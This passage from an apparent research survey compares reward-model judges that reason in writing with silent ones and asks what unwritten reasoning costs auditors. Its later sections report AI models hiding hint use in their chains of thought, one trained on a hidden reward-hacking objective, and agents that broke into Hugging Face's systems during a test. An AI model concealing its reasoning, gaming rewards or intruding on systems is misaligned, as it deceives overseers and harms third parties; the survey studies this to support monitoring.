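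Written reasoning removes much of this information. After a model has written reasoning that supports a score of 7, it puts nearly all its probability on 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. When Wang and colleagues used average scores, judges that wrote no reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Without written reasoning, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

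Written reasoning still mostly helped when the judge only had to name the better of two answers. Without it, a small judge called Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one test. The models date from 2024 and wrote only a brief explanation, so the result may not apply to judges trained to reason at length. The spread is lost partly because the judge relies on one explanation, so averaging over many, as Zhang and colleagues did with 32 checks of each solution, should restore some of it.

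### Judges as teachers

A more accurate judge isn't always better for training another model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge creative writing, some with reasoning before the verdict and some without. The training labels came from a 32B judge that had learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the 32B judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

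The researchers then used the smaller judges to train story-writing models. Each writer produced two stories, the judge picked one, and training made the writer more likely to produce similar stories. In seven of eight matched settings, the 32B judge gave higher ratings to the writer trained by the silent judge.

These results don't establish that silent judges train better writers, because the 32B judge also gives its verdict without reasoning and may share their preferences. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the silent judge's writer in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Highly rated writing could also be dull. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the silent judge's writer began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues did find, however, that a reasoning judge could train a worse writer as it became more accurate. A version that was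 right 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that was right 82.3%.

### Computation, training data or content

If a reward model performs better when it writes out its reasoning, the cause may be the extra computation, what it learned from its training data, or the content of the text it reads back. Different comparisons provide evidence about each explanation.

Extra computation alone seems to help little. Jayarao and colleagues combined three verdicts from the non-thinking 4B model, which tripled the computation and raised average accuracy by about one point. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took eight times the computation and added 4.5 points, while thinking took less than twice the computation and added 10.5 points. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over as many as 16 critiques, which added at most 0.7 points on reasoning tasks and nothing reliable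 elsewhere. The two-turn model of Jiao and colleagues became less accurate when they gave it a third or fourth turn.

Most of these methods add computation in parallel, though, so the gain could still come from the serial depth that written steps provide. RM-R1 and the models in *Reward Reasoning Model* became more accurate when they could write more tokens, but this doesn't show whether the extra steps or the extra content helped, because a higher token limit allows more of both.

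Critique-out-Loud models may owe part of their advantage to better training data. They learned from critiques by a much larger model, while their scalar counterparts learned only from preferences. Training data can't explain the gains that Jayarao and colleagues found, because the weights were identical with thinking on and off. DirectJudge also had the same data as its reasoning counterpart. Among judges that write out their reasoning, learning from examples of reasoning may matter less than reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues raised a 4B judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.7% by training it on a larger model's reasoning, and to 83.2% by reinforcement learning, which used no example reasoning.

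Another experiment by Chen and colleagues bears most directly on whether models can internalise reasoning. They trained a model on the distilled reasoning and then on verdicts alone, so that it no longer wrote any reasoning. It averaged 77.8% on the three tests, barely above the 77.4% of a model that had never seen the reasoning, and well below RM-R1's 81.2%. In this case, training on the distilled reasoning helped little once the model stopped writing its reasoning out. The later training on verdicts may have overwritten what the model had learned, so other ways of removing the written reasoning could work better.

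The content of the text matters in at least some cases. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained scorers on critiques from different models. With a LLaMA-7B scorer, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo improved all the results, while those from a small Llama 2 model made several worse. Both gave the scorer extra text to process, so the difference must come largely from what the critiques contained. Jayarao and colleagues found that a judge can also use an answer it hadn't worked out itself. Showing the non-thinking 4B judge a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its accuracy by about six points, using roughly 1.4 times the computation.

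Neither result shows that a judge relies on the text it wrote, since it might reach its verdict first and then write a justification. Editing the judge's reasoning would test this more directly. In the streaming example from *Generative Verifiers*, researchers could change the price of the two discounted services in the judge's written check from the correct $16 to $8, the incorrect figure in the proposed solution, and let the judge continue. If it still rejected the solution, its verdict would not depend on that line alone.

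## Reward models trained to reason that score without writing

A reward model that judges better when it writes might keep some of that advantage after it stops writing, if learning to reason also changed how it reads an answer. Testing this takes two models and three scores. One model trains only on verdicts. The other also trains on written reasoning, and researchers score it twice, once when it writes before judging and once when it has to judge immediately. The share of the gain that survives without text is

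share kept = (silent score − verdict-only score) / (writing score − verdict-only score)

In a hypothetical example, the verdict-only model gets 70% of its verdicts right, and the reasoning model gets 80% right when it writes out its reasoning and 76% when it doesn't. Learning to reason then added ten percentage points with writing and six without it, so 60% of the gain remained. The other four points depended on the writing, either on its content or on the extra computation.

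The calculation can be unreliable if writing helps only a little. If the verdict-only model scored 70% and the writing model 71%, a one-point error in the silent score would change the share by 100 percentage points. An error that large is quite possible, since a score near 80% on RewardBench has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A low silent score also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing it could use silently, because a model that has always written before judging may do badly just from lack of practice at judging without writing.

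Most studies report only two of the three scores needed: one from a model trained only on verdicts, one from a model that writes out its reasoning, and one from that same reasoning model when it doesn't write. Jayarao and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 weights with thinking on and off, but trained no verdict-only model. *Reward Reasoning Model* compared a verdict-only model, DirectJudge, with one that writes out its reasoning, but didn't test the second model without writing. Chen and colleagues came closer with RM-R1. They trained a model first on reasoning and then on bare verdicts, and it kept about a tenth of the gain, though the second step may have erased some of it.

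### A fast verdict and a slow one from the same weights

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report all three scores in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, although they mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed for judging. They started with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and about 20,000 pairs of answers. In the first stage, they trained the model to name the better of two answers to a question, A or B, as its first token. In the second stage, they added the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason in writing before the verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

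Both modes use the same weights, so the researchers could measure the model's immediate verdicts before and after it learned to reason about them. JudgeBench, the last test in the table, measures whether a model can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair on difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Model | Training | Verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
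| 4B | verdicts only | immediate | 86.0% | 77.8% | 66.9% |
| 4B | verdicts, then reasoning | immediate | 85.9% | 77.7% | 67.0% |
| 4B | verdicts, then reasoning | after writing | 90.5% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| 8B | verdicts only | immediate | 87.8% | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| 8B | verdicts, then reasoning | immediate | 87.5% | 80.2% | 65.1% |
| 8B | verdicts, then reasoning | after writing | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |

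The models gained almost nothing when they scored without writing. Averaged over the three tests, the 8B model gained 6.7 points when it wrote and 0.2 points, about 3% as much, when it didn't. The 4B model kept none of its gain. Wu and colleagues treat the unchanged fast scores as good news, since learning to reason had not made them worse. But these results are also the clearest evidence so far that a reward model can learn to judge better when it writes without judging any better when it doesn't.

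However, the experiment shows only that a little more practice at written judging didn't improve quick verdicts. Reinforcement learning rewarded only verdicts that came after "tie" and a written analysis, so nothing in the second stage encouraged a better first token. That stage was also short, at 400 training steps. More importantly, Qwen3 had already had plenty of training in written reasoning before Wu and colleagues began, so any benefit of that training to quick verdicts is included in all three scores, even the verdict-only model's. A model that had never learned to reason would be a better baseline.

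Learning to judge quickly in the first stage does seem to have helped the models learn to judge with written reasoning, though the models that went through both stages also had more training overall. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the 8B model's written verdicts were 4.3 points less accurate on RewardBench and 4.8 points less accurate on RM-Bench. The 4B model scored only 55.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 69.4% after both stages, and it often failed to reach a definite verdict.

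Writing out its reasoning helped the 8B model mostly in mathematics and code, as earlier comparisons would suggest. On RM-Bench, it added 13.7 points in mathematics and 10.9 in code, but only 1.2 in chat and 1.4 in safety. The gains in chat and safety were so small that a judge scoring without writing had almost nothing to preserve.

The finished system uses the probabilities behind its immediate verdict to decide whether to write out its reasoning. It writes only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the other reflects how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. On RM-Bench, the 8B system skipped writing in 36% of cases. In those cases, 5% of its immediate verdicts were wrong, compared with about 20% of immediate verdicts overall. Across the three tests, the system was as accurate as one that always wrote and used 22.5% fewer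 tokens.

### Learning to solve problems as well as judge them

An older experiment gives a more hopeful result. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained their direct verifier, which answers only "Yes" or "No", to write correct solutions as well, by minimising

total loss = verdict loss + λ × solution loss

where λ sets how much the solutions count. When they tested the verifier, it gave only its verdict. They compared it with a verifier for which λ was zero, so that it learned from verdicts alone.

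Learning to write solutions improved the verifier's direct verdicts on all three kinds of task: joining the last letters of a list of words, sorting words alphabetically, and solving the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The researchers measured this by how often the verifier's top-rated solution was correct. Giving solution training a weight (λ) of 1/4 worked well for GSM8K, but too much weight made the verdicts worse.

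The extra solutions came from the correct solutions that the verifier was already learning to approve. The verifier therefore learned an additional task without seeing new text, much like T5 when Hsieh and colleagues taught it to explain answers as a side task. A plausible explanation is that a network that has learned to predict the next correct step assigns a low probability to any wrong step it reads, and can use this in its verdict. Reinforcement learning on written judgements, as in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, doesn't train the network to predict the solutions it reads.

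This experiment includes a score for a model trained only on verdicts, and a score without writing for a model that also learned from reasoning. But the second model learned how to solve problems, not how to check solutions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a chain-of-thought verifier, which did substantially better than the direct one when it wrote out its check. The experiment lacks a score for that verifier without the written check. They could have obtained one by asking it directly whether the answer was correct, instead of first prompting it to verify the solution step by step.

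### Judging in continuous states

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, removed the text but kept some of the steps. Their model, LatentGRM, is a continuous-thought model that compares two answers. It learned from 35,612 comparisons, each with a request, two answers, a rubric (a list of criteria for that request) and a written evaluation that goes through the criteria one at a time. In one example, where the correct result of a calculation is −4, the evaluation marks the accuracy criterion as "Met" by the answer that gives −4 and "Not Met" by the answer that gives 0, then explains why the correct answer wins.

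These evaluations average 773 tokens. A network called the encoder compresses each one into about 97 continuous states. It divides the text into pieces of about eight tokens and, at the end of each piece, produces a hidden state that reflects everything up to that point. The hidden state is then turned into weights on the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. Only the ten largest weights are kept, rescaled so that they add up to 1. The continuous state is the weighted average

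z = w₁ × E(token 1) + … + w₁₀ × E(token 10)

where E(token) is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. The result is a blend of ten tokens that the network can take in where it would normally take one. To make the blends informative, a second network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from the blends produced so far.

The judge starts as a copy of this decoder. It learns to produce the encoder's blends from the request, the rubric and the two answers, without the written evaluation. The loss has one term for the mismatch between the judge's blends and the encoder's, and another for the final verdict. In use, the judge feeds each blend back in as its next input until it predicts a marker that ends the reasoning, then outputs "Response A" or "Response B". Random noise makes its blends vary between runs, so it can judge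 the same pair several times and take a majority vote.

Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with judges that write out their evaluations. Both kinds of judge were trained from the same Qwen3 models on the same data and received the same rubrics. Across eight test sets, with five votes per pair, LatentGRM averaged 67.8% with 4 billion parameters and 69.0% with 8 billion, while the writing judges averaged 67.0% and 68.1%.

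LatentGRM was also 6.1 to 7.0 times as fast as the writing judge on the four test sets that the researchers timed. On RewardBench's chat questions, it took about 74 steps per run, compared with 660 for the writing judge. With five votes per pair, it finished these questions in 88 seconds on eight graphics processors, while the writing judge took 540 seconds. When the researchers forced both judges to take 50 steps, their times were nearly equal, so the speedup came from taking fewer steps.

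Writing out the reasoning hardly helped on these tests, so matching the judge that does so is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also trained an 8B judge on the verdicts alone and tested it on four of the eight test sets. Precise IF tests whether a judge can tell if an answer follows exact instructions, and Focus tests whether it can recognise an answer that stays on topic. The last column gives the mean of the four scores.

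| 8B judge | Votes | Chat | Chat Hard | Precise IF | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 1 | 90.9% | 67.2% | 35.9% | 85.2% | 69.8% |
| Written evaluation | 1 | 89.8% | 69.8% | 31.9% | 77.9% | 67.4% |
| LatentGRM | 1 | 88.7% | 70.5% | 37.9% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Verdicts only | 5 | 91.6% | 67.4% | 41.6% | 86.6% | 71.8% |
| Written evaluation | 5 | 91.8% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 81.1% | 72.1% |
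| LatentGRM | 5 | 89.9% | 73.0% | 43.4% | 87.5% | 73.5% |

With one vote, the judge that wrote out its reasoning scored 2.5 points lower than the judge trained only on verdicts, and with five votes it scored 0.3 points higher. Writing therefore produced almost no gain for LatentGRM to preserve, so the share of the gain it kept can't be meaningfully calculated. These four test sets also leave out mathematics and code, where written reasoning helps reward models most.

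LatentGRM beat the verdict-only judge by 0.6 points with one vote and 1.7 with five. The clearest difference was on Chat Hard, where it led by 5.6 points with five votes. That set has only 456 pairs, so that lead is about 25 pairs.

Even this advantage depended on where the encoder divided the text. The main version is designed to cut at the ends of sentences, clauses or criteria. A simpler version compressed the same evaluations into the same number of states but cut after every eight tokens. With five votes, it averaged 71.7%, no better than the verdict-only judge.

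The researchers don't report a score for the writing judge with its writing switched off. LatentGRM's score can't substitute for it, because LatentGRM was trained differently and takes dozens of continuous steps before its verdict. The researchers also didn't measure LatentGRM's accuracy with those steps removed, which is how others found that Coconut hardly used its continuous thoughts on logic puzzles. LatentGRM's lead over the verdict-only judge could therefore come from learning from evaluations, from the extra steps, or from both.

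### Replaying the judge's states under another rubric

A different experiment does show that LatentGRM's states can affect its verdicts. Yuan and colleagues took 398 pairs of answers and changed one criterion in each rubric so that it favoured a particular answer. In one pair, both answers correctly name the creators of Superman, but one is a single sentence and the other adds details about the first comic. The researchers changed the criterion from conciseness to "thorough and enriching details", which favours the longer answer. As a control, they also reworded the original criterion without changing its meaning.

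They measured the judge's preference as

D = ln P(favoured answer) − ln P(other answer)

When LatentGRM judged under the altered rubric, D rose by an average of 4.58 by the end of its reasoning. A shift of that size would raise the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to about 99%. Rewording the criterion had a much smaller effect.

The altered rubric could have caused that shift directly, since the judge can still read it when giving its verdict. To isolate the effect of the states, the researchers recorded those that LatentGRM produced under the altered rubric and replayed them in a prompt containing the original rubric. D still rose by 2.75, which is about 60% of the full shift and enough to move an undecided judge to about 94%. The replayed states must have caused this rise, because the prompt had not changed.

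The replayed states might carry an assessment of each criterion or only the conclusion. The written evaluations that LatentGRM learned to imitate end with a paragraph explaining which answer is better, so its last few states may amount to "the longer answer wins". That fits the results, since replaying only the early states had little effect and the influence grew as more were added. A sharper test would alter only the states for one criterion and check whether this changed how much that criterion counted toward the verdict. The experiment is good evidence that the states influence the verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge works through the rubric silently.

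### Turning the states back into text

Yuan and colleagues also trained a separate model, the Latent Trace Interpreter, to turn a completed sequence of states into a written evaluation. It reads the request, the rubric and the two answers, followed by the saved states. It does not affect the verdict and runs afterwards only if someone wants an explanation.

The main test was whether the interpreter could recover the label that the original evaluation gave each criterion ("Met", "Not Met" or "Partial"). It got every label right in 94% of fully labelled evaluations. A version that saw the request, rubric and answers but not the states did so in 19%, so most of the information about the labels must have come from the states. The interpreter's justifications for the labels were also closer to the originals than the other version's were, though they matched less exactly than the labels did.

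But the encoder, not the judge, produced these states, and it had read the written evaluation in order to compress it. The test therefore shows that about a hundred blends can store an evaluation of several hundred words well enough for another network to recover it, but not that the judge's own states contain such an evaluation when no written one exists. A test on the judge's states would be harder to score, because there would be no original text to compare the reconstruction with.

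The interpreter can also write coherent text that contains a mistake. One evaluation was of answers to how many ways the letters of MADAM can be arranged, which is 5! / (2! × 2!) = 30. One answer used the right formula but miscalculated the result as 60, and the original evaluation marked it as failing the criterion for applying the formula correctly. The interpreter marked that criterion as met, although its text elsewhere described the calculation as wrong. It got the other 15 labels right.

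The researchers then tested whether the restored text was useful feedback. An untrained copy of the Qwen3 8B base model revised 240 answers without seeing the rubric. Without feedback, 34% of the revised answers met every criterion. That share rose to 57% with the writing judge's evaluation and 58% with the interpreter's text. Inserting LatentGRM's blends directly into the reviser's input gave 42%, although the reviser had not been trained to use them.

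The interpreter's text may have helped the reviser mainly by conveying the rubric's criteria, which the interpreter can read and the reviser can't. This makes it hard to attribute the result to the latent states. The researchers could check this by giving the reviser feedback from the version of the interpreter that gets the rubric but not the states.

### Scalar heads on reasoning models

None of the judges described so far uses a scalar head to output only a number. The nearest equivalent of the three-way comparison would be to attach identical scalar heads to a language model before and after it learned to reason, then train both versions on the same preferences. Neither version would write anything, so any difference between them would come from the reasoning training.

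Half of this comparison has been made. Skywork-Reward-V2, one of Wu and colleagues' baselines, is a family of scalar reward models, and some versions are built on Qwen3, which had already learned to reason in writing. The 8B Qwen3 version averages 83.2% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. That is one point below the 84.2% that Wu and colleagues' own Qwen3-based model averages when it writes out its reasoning. Their model averages 77.6% when it judges immediately.

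The Skywork model learned from about 20 million annotations, though, roughly a thousand times as many examples as Wu and colleagues used. Its score suggests that, with enough data, a model can close much of the gap between quick and written verdicts on these tests without writing. The score doesn't show whether Qwen3's reasoning training contributed. Testing that would require a matching scalar model built on a version of Qwen3 without that training.

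*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) attached a scalar head to a different kind of reasoning model. The result, LatentRM, scores the continuous thoughts of models such as Coconut and CODI. These scores can help choose between a model's several attempts at the same problem.

The researchers created the training data by letting the solver continue from each thought several times and recording how often it reached the right answer. If three of four continuations were correct, the thought would get a label of 0.75. LatentRM takes the problem and the thoughts so far as input and scores each thought. It learns to give higher scores to the more promising of several thoughts at the same step. Attempts are ranked by the sum of their thoughts' scores.

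In one experiment on GSM8K, choosing the attempt with the highest LatentRM score gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for taking the most common answer. On a version with larger numbers, the accuracies were 7.8% and 6.1%. An untrained scalar head reached only 28.9% on GSM8K, so the trained head had learned something about which thoughts lead to correct answers. The gains are small and the solvers were weak, but the results show that a scalar model can extract some information about the quality of reasoning that people can't read.

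The LatentRM paper reports none of the three scores in the comparison, because its experiments didn't include training a judge on written reasoning or testing one with and without writing. LatentRM evaluates the solver's reasoning, and it could do this by recognising familiar patterns in the solver's thoughts, without reasoning itself.

### Rewards from inside a one-word verdict

Even when a judge model writes only one word, it may be possible to tell which parts of an answer influenced it. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train other models. Its judge reads an answer and a criterion, then outputs "True" or "False". Ordinarily, the whole answer would receive a single reward based on that verdict. *Grad2Reward* instead divides the reward among the answer's tokens, according to how much each contributed to the verdict.

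The method calculates the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, which measures how a small change in each token's input numbers would change the verdict. For token t, the contribution is

b_t = g_t · e_t

where e_t is the list of numbers that represents the token, g_t is the gradient for that list, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A softmax then turns the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1. If the reward is 1 and a token's share is 0.02, the token receives 0.02.

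The judge was a frozen copy of the model in training, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger judge. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. Training with one reward for the whole answer raised this to 39.5, and dividing the reward raised it to 44.5. Dividing it by the size of the gradients alone gave at most 38.7, so the improvement depended on how the contributions were calculated. A judge with 30 billion parameters raised the score only slightly, to 45.9.

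The results in *Grad2Reward* support the claim that a one-word verdict depends more on some tokens than on others, in a way that is useful for training. They don't establish the paper's stronger claim that the judge implicitly evaluates the reasoning in an answer while processing it. A token can influence a verdict because it contains a key fact or because it is a stylistic cue that the judge has learned to reward. The shares don't distinguish between these two cases, and since they are always positive, they can't mark a token as a mistake in an answer that the judge approves.

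*Grad2Reward* did not train its judge, so it supplies none of the three scores either. Its method could still be useful in the full comparison. Applying it to a verdict-only judge and to a reasoning judge with its written reasoning switched off could show whether learning to reason had made the second judge's verdict depend more on the tokens that contain an error.

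## What unwritten reasoning costs auditors

Reward models that write no reasoning are fast, and on many tests they are nearly as accurate as those that do. But an auditor, who has to work out from outside why a system gave an output, has much less evidence when the model gives only a score. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is part of that evidence, but it can be false, so how much auditors lose without it depends on how far they could have relied on it.

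### What an auditor can do with a written step

Suppose a city uses a model to score applications for home-repair grants, and one application gets 0.31, below the cut-off of 0.5. If the model wrote out its reasoning, an auditor might read that the household earns $41,000 and doesn't qualify because the limit is $30,000. The auditor would see that the form gives the income as $14,000, so the model applied the rule correctly but misread a number. The applicant would know what to dispute and could send a payslip.

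The written step is also useful when the verdict is correct. If the applicant rents the home and only owners qualify, the model was right to reject the application, but only by luck, because it misread the applicant's income. Anyone who checked only the verdict would miss the error, and the model could go on misreading other people's incomes.

A score of 0.31 with no explanation could come from a misread income, a misapplied limit or an irrelevant cue such as poor spelling. An auditor who can run the model can test for these causes, for example by changing the income on the form to see whether the score moves. These tests take little time with a fast model, and they show what the score depends on, which a written explanation may not. But the auditor has to guess which detail to change, and the applicant usually can't run the model.

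Written reasoning is especially valuable after an incident that nobody can rerun. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's hidden states during the incident. Without the transcripts, the investigators might have established what the agents did, but they would have had little evidence of why.

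OpenAI also estimated that its chain-of-thought monitoring system, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry supports such monitoring but points out that the transcripts are the AI system's description of itself, so the investigation was only as reliable as that description.

### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

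Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges that write give the same reasons as people. They started with pairs of answers for which human experts had explained their preference. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven of them. The model under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. No reason can count twice, so a model can't match several human reasons with one broad remark. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

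RC = average over all cases of (total score of the best matching / number of human reasons)

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B because answer A left out the name, used hashtags and went over the limit, although B failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four points and scored 75%. o3-mini scored zero. It praised the emoji in B's advertisements and mentioned their "Under 100 Characters" label without checking their length.

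Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found the same difference on average. The two OpenAI models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but agreed much less with the experts' reasons. An auditor who saw only the verdicts could not have told the models in either pair apart.

Even the best models scored only about 40%. That sounds worse than it is, because each model had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so it could not match all seven in the longest cases. A model may also have good reasons that the experts didn't mention. The ranking of models is more dependable than the scores. It stayed similar when the researchers used creative writing and a different group of annotators, and changing the model that did the matching hardly affected the results.

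The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models as judges. One version of each earned a reward for correct verdicts only. The other earned

reward = agreement with human reasons × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

where agreement counts for more if the matching reasons come early in the list.

| Measure | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
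| Agreement with experts' reasons | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| The same, on creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 14B model | not given | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14B model | not given | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 30B model | not given | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B model | not given | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training the model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. When the reward also covered reasons, that share fell to almost zero, even though both versions earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts during training.

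The researchers call a correct verdict with bad reasons "deceptive alignment", which usually refers to a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Nothing in these results suggests pretence. Careful checking had little effect on the reward, so training favoured cues that were easier to use.

The gains of six and nine points on JudgeBench suggest that rewarding a judge for giving human reasons taught it more than how to write what experts write, because the gains are in its verdicts. But when the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with them.

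Nobody can calculate rationale consistency for a scalar reward model, because it outputs no reasons. Like the version whose reasons got worse, it is trained only on verdicts, so it could come to rely on the same superficial cues without any sign of the change in its output.

### How one flaw reaches many models

A small flaw in a reward model can become a large one in the models it trains. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during this training. The ideal result is then

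π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the implicit reward formula rearranged. Now r is the reward model's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a bulleted list. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the predicted chance that a person prefers the one with the list rises from 50% to 62%. This might barely change the reward model's score on an accuracy test. But if β is 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a list by e⁵, or about 148. A model that used lists in 1% of its answers would end up using them in 60%. Real training doesn't go that far, but it pushes in the same direction.

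Developers can use one reward model to train several language models, so its preference for bulleted lists can enter all of them. An auditor who examines one of those language models will find too many lists, but the cause is in the reward model. If the reward model wrote critiques, some might include praise for bulleted lists, which would give the auditor a lead that a score alone does not.

There is some direct evidence that flaws spread this way. Wang and colleagues used each version of their 30B judge to train a copy of the same language model. On creative writing, the model scored 62.0% when its judge had learned only from verdicts and 69.1% when its judge had also learned from reasons. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a gap within the margin of error. The judges differed only in how the researchers had rewarded them, so the difference in writing quality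 came from what the judges had learned. However, both judges write out their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of leaving it unwritten.

### Written reasons can be false

The main objection is that auditors may lose little when the text disappears, because it was never an accurate record. In 2025, Anthropic tested how often reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, which pointed to the right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. For example, a hint might say that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or include the answer in invented metadata. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

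Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on more worrying hints, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to be brief.

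Anthropic gave an earlier version of Claude more training in reasoning, using hard mathematics and programming problems and rewarding only correct results. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. On a question about what increases cancer risk, the hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. For an auditor, such an argument is worse than a bare answer because it gives a plausible but false explanation of why the model chose that answer.

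These results show that a chain of thought can't be treated as a complete account of a model's reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about how useful chains of thought are in general. The exact rates depend on how strictly one judges whether a chain of thought relied on the hint, and Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are unlike real work. More importantly, it also points out that the models didn't need their chains of thought to do these tasks. Copying an answer from a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the models needed to write down very little.

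### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading chains of thought on the limited number of sequential steps a model can take in one forward pass. It gives two reasons why a model's text might be informative. The model may tend to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to, though training could remove this habit. Or it may have to write because the task takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows.

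In the cup problem, a model that has to follow a ball through thousands of shuffles needs to write down positions along the way, and an auditor can check them. If the prompt contains a note that the ball is under cup 3, the model can copy the note and write anything about the shuffles. Anthropic's experiment resembles the second case.

Anthropic found that models disclosed their use of hints less often on harder questions. This seems to contradict the argument, because one would expect models to depend more on their text when questions are harder. The likely explanation is that copying an answer from a hint is easy however hard the question is to solve, so the difficulty that matters is that of the method the model actually uses.

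Korbak and colleagues caution that even when a model needs to write out reasoning to do a task, the text may contain only some of the relevant reasoning. A model could in principle use words in ways that people can't decode, though current models mostly use them as people do. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning. Harmless-looking text is therefore not strong evidence that a model is safe when the model could have done the task without writing.

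The better models get at reasoning without a written chain of thought, the fewer tasks the argument applies to, as Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025. AISI estimates reported by 凤凰网 suggest that GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve a mathematics problem that takes a strong student 20 minutes without written working, which earlier models needed. Pachocki, Wang, Low and their colleagues at OpenAI expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

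On longer tasks, the model still has to write something, but it could do more of its reasoning between written steps. An auditor would then have fewer steps to check. It is unclear how much models already do this, because a model has to learn to skip steps, and the small networks in He et al. failed to learn this.

Auditors can rely less on the written reasoning of reward models, because most verdicts are short tasks. The necessity argument gives some support to written reasons for verdicts on mathematics and code, where writing helped Wu and colleagues' 8B judge most. In chat, writing helped the judge very little, so it could usually have reached the same verdict without it. A written critique of a chat answer is therefore weak evidence of what decided the verdict, even if the critique sounds sensible.

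This argument also conflicts with the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, which is to train the judge's stated reasons directly. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look a certain way may make it a less faithful record, although they allow that such training could also make models reason more safely. A judge whose reasons agree with experts' more often may be a better judge, but its text is then less useful as independent evidence, because training has already shaped it to please its readers.

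### Looking inside the model instead

Auditors could do without written reasoning if they could read a model's internals well enough. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed flaws. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. They examined the model's internal features, searched the data and questioned the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

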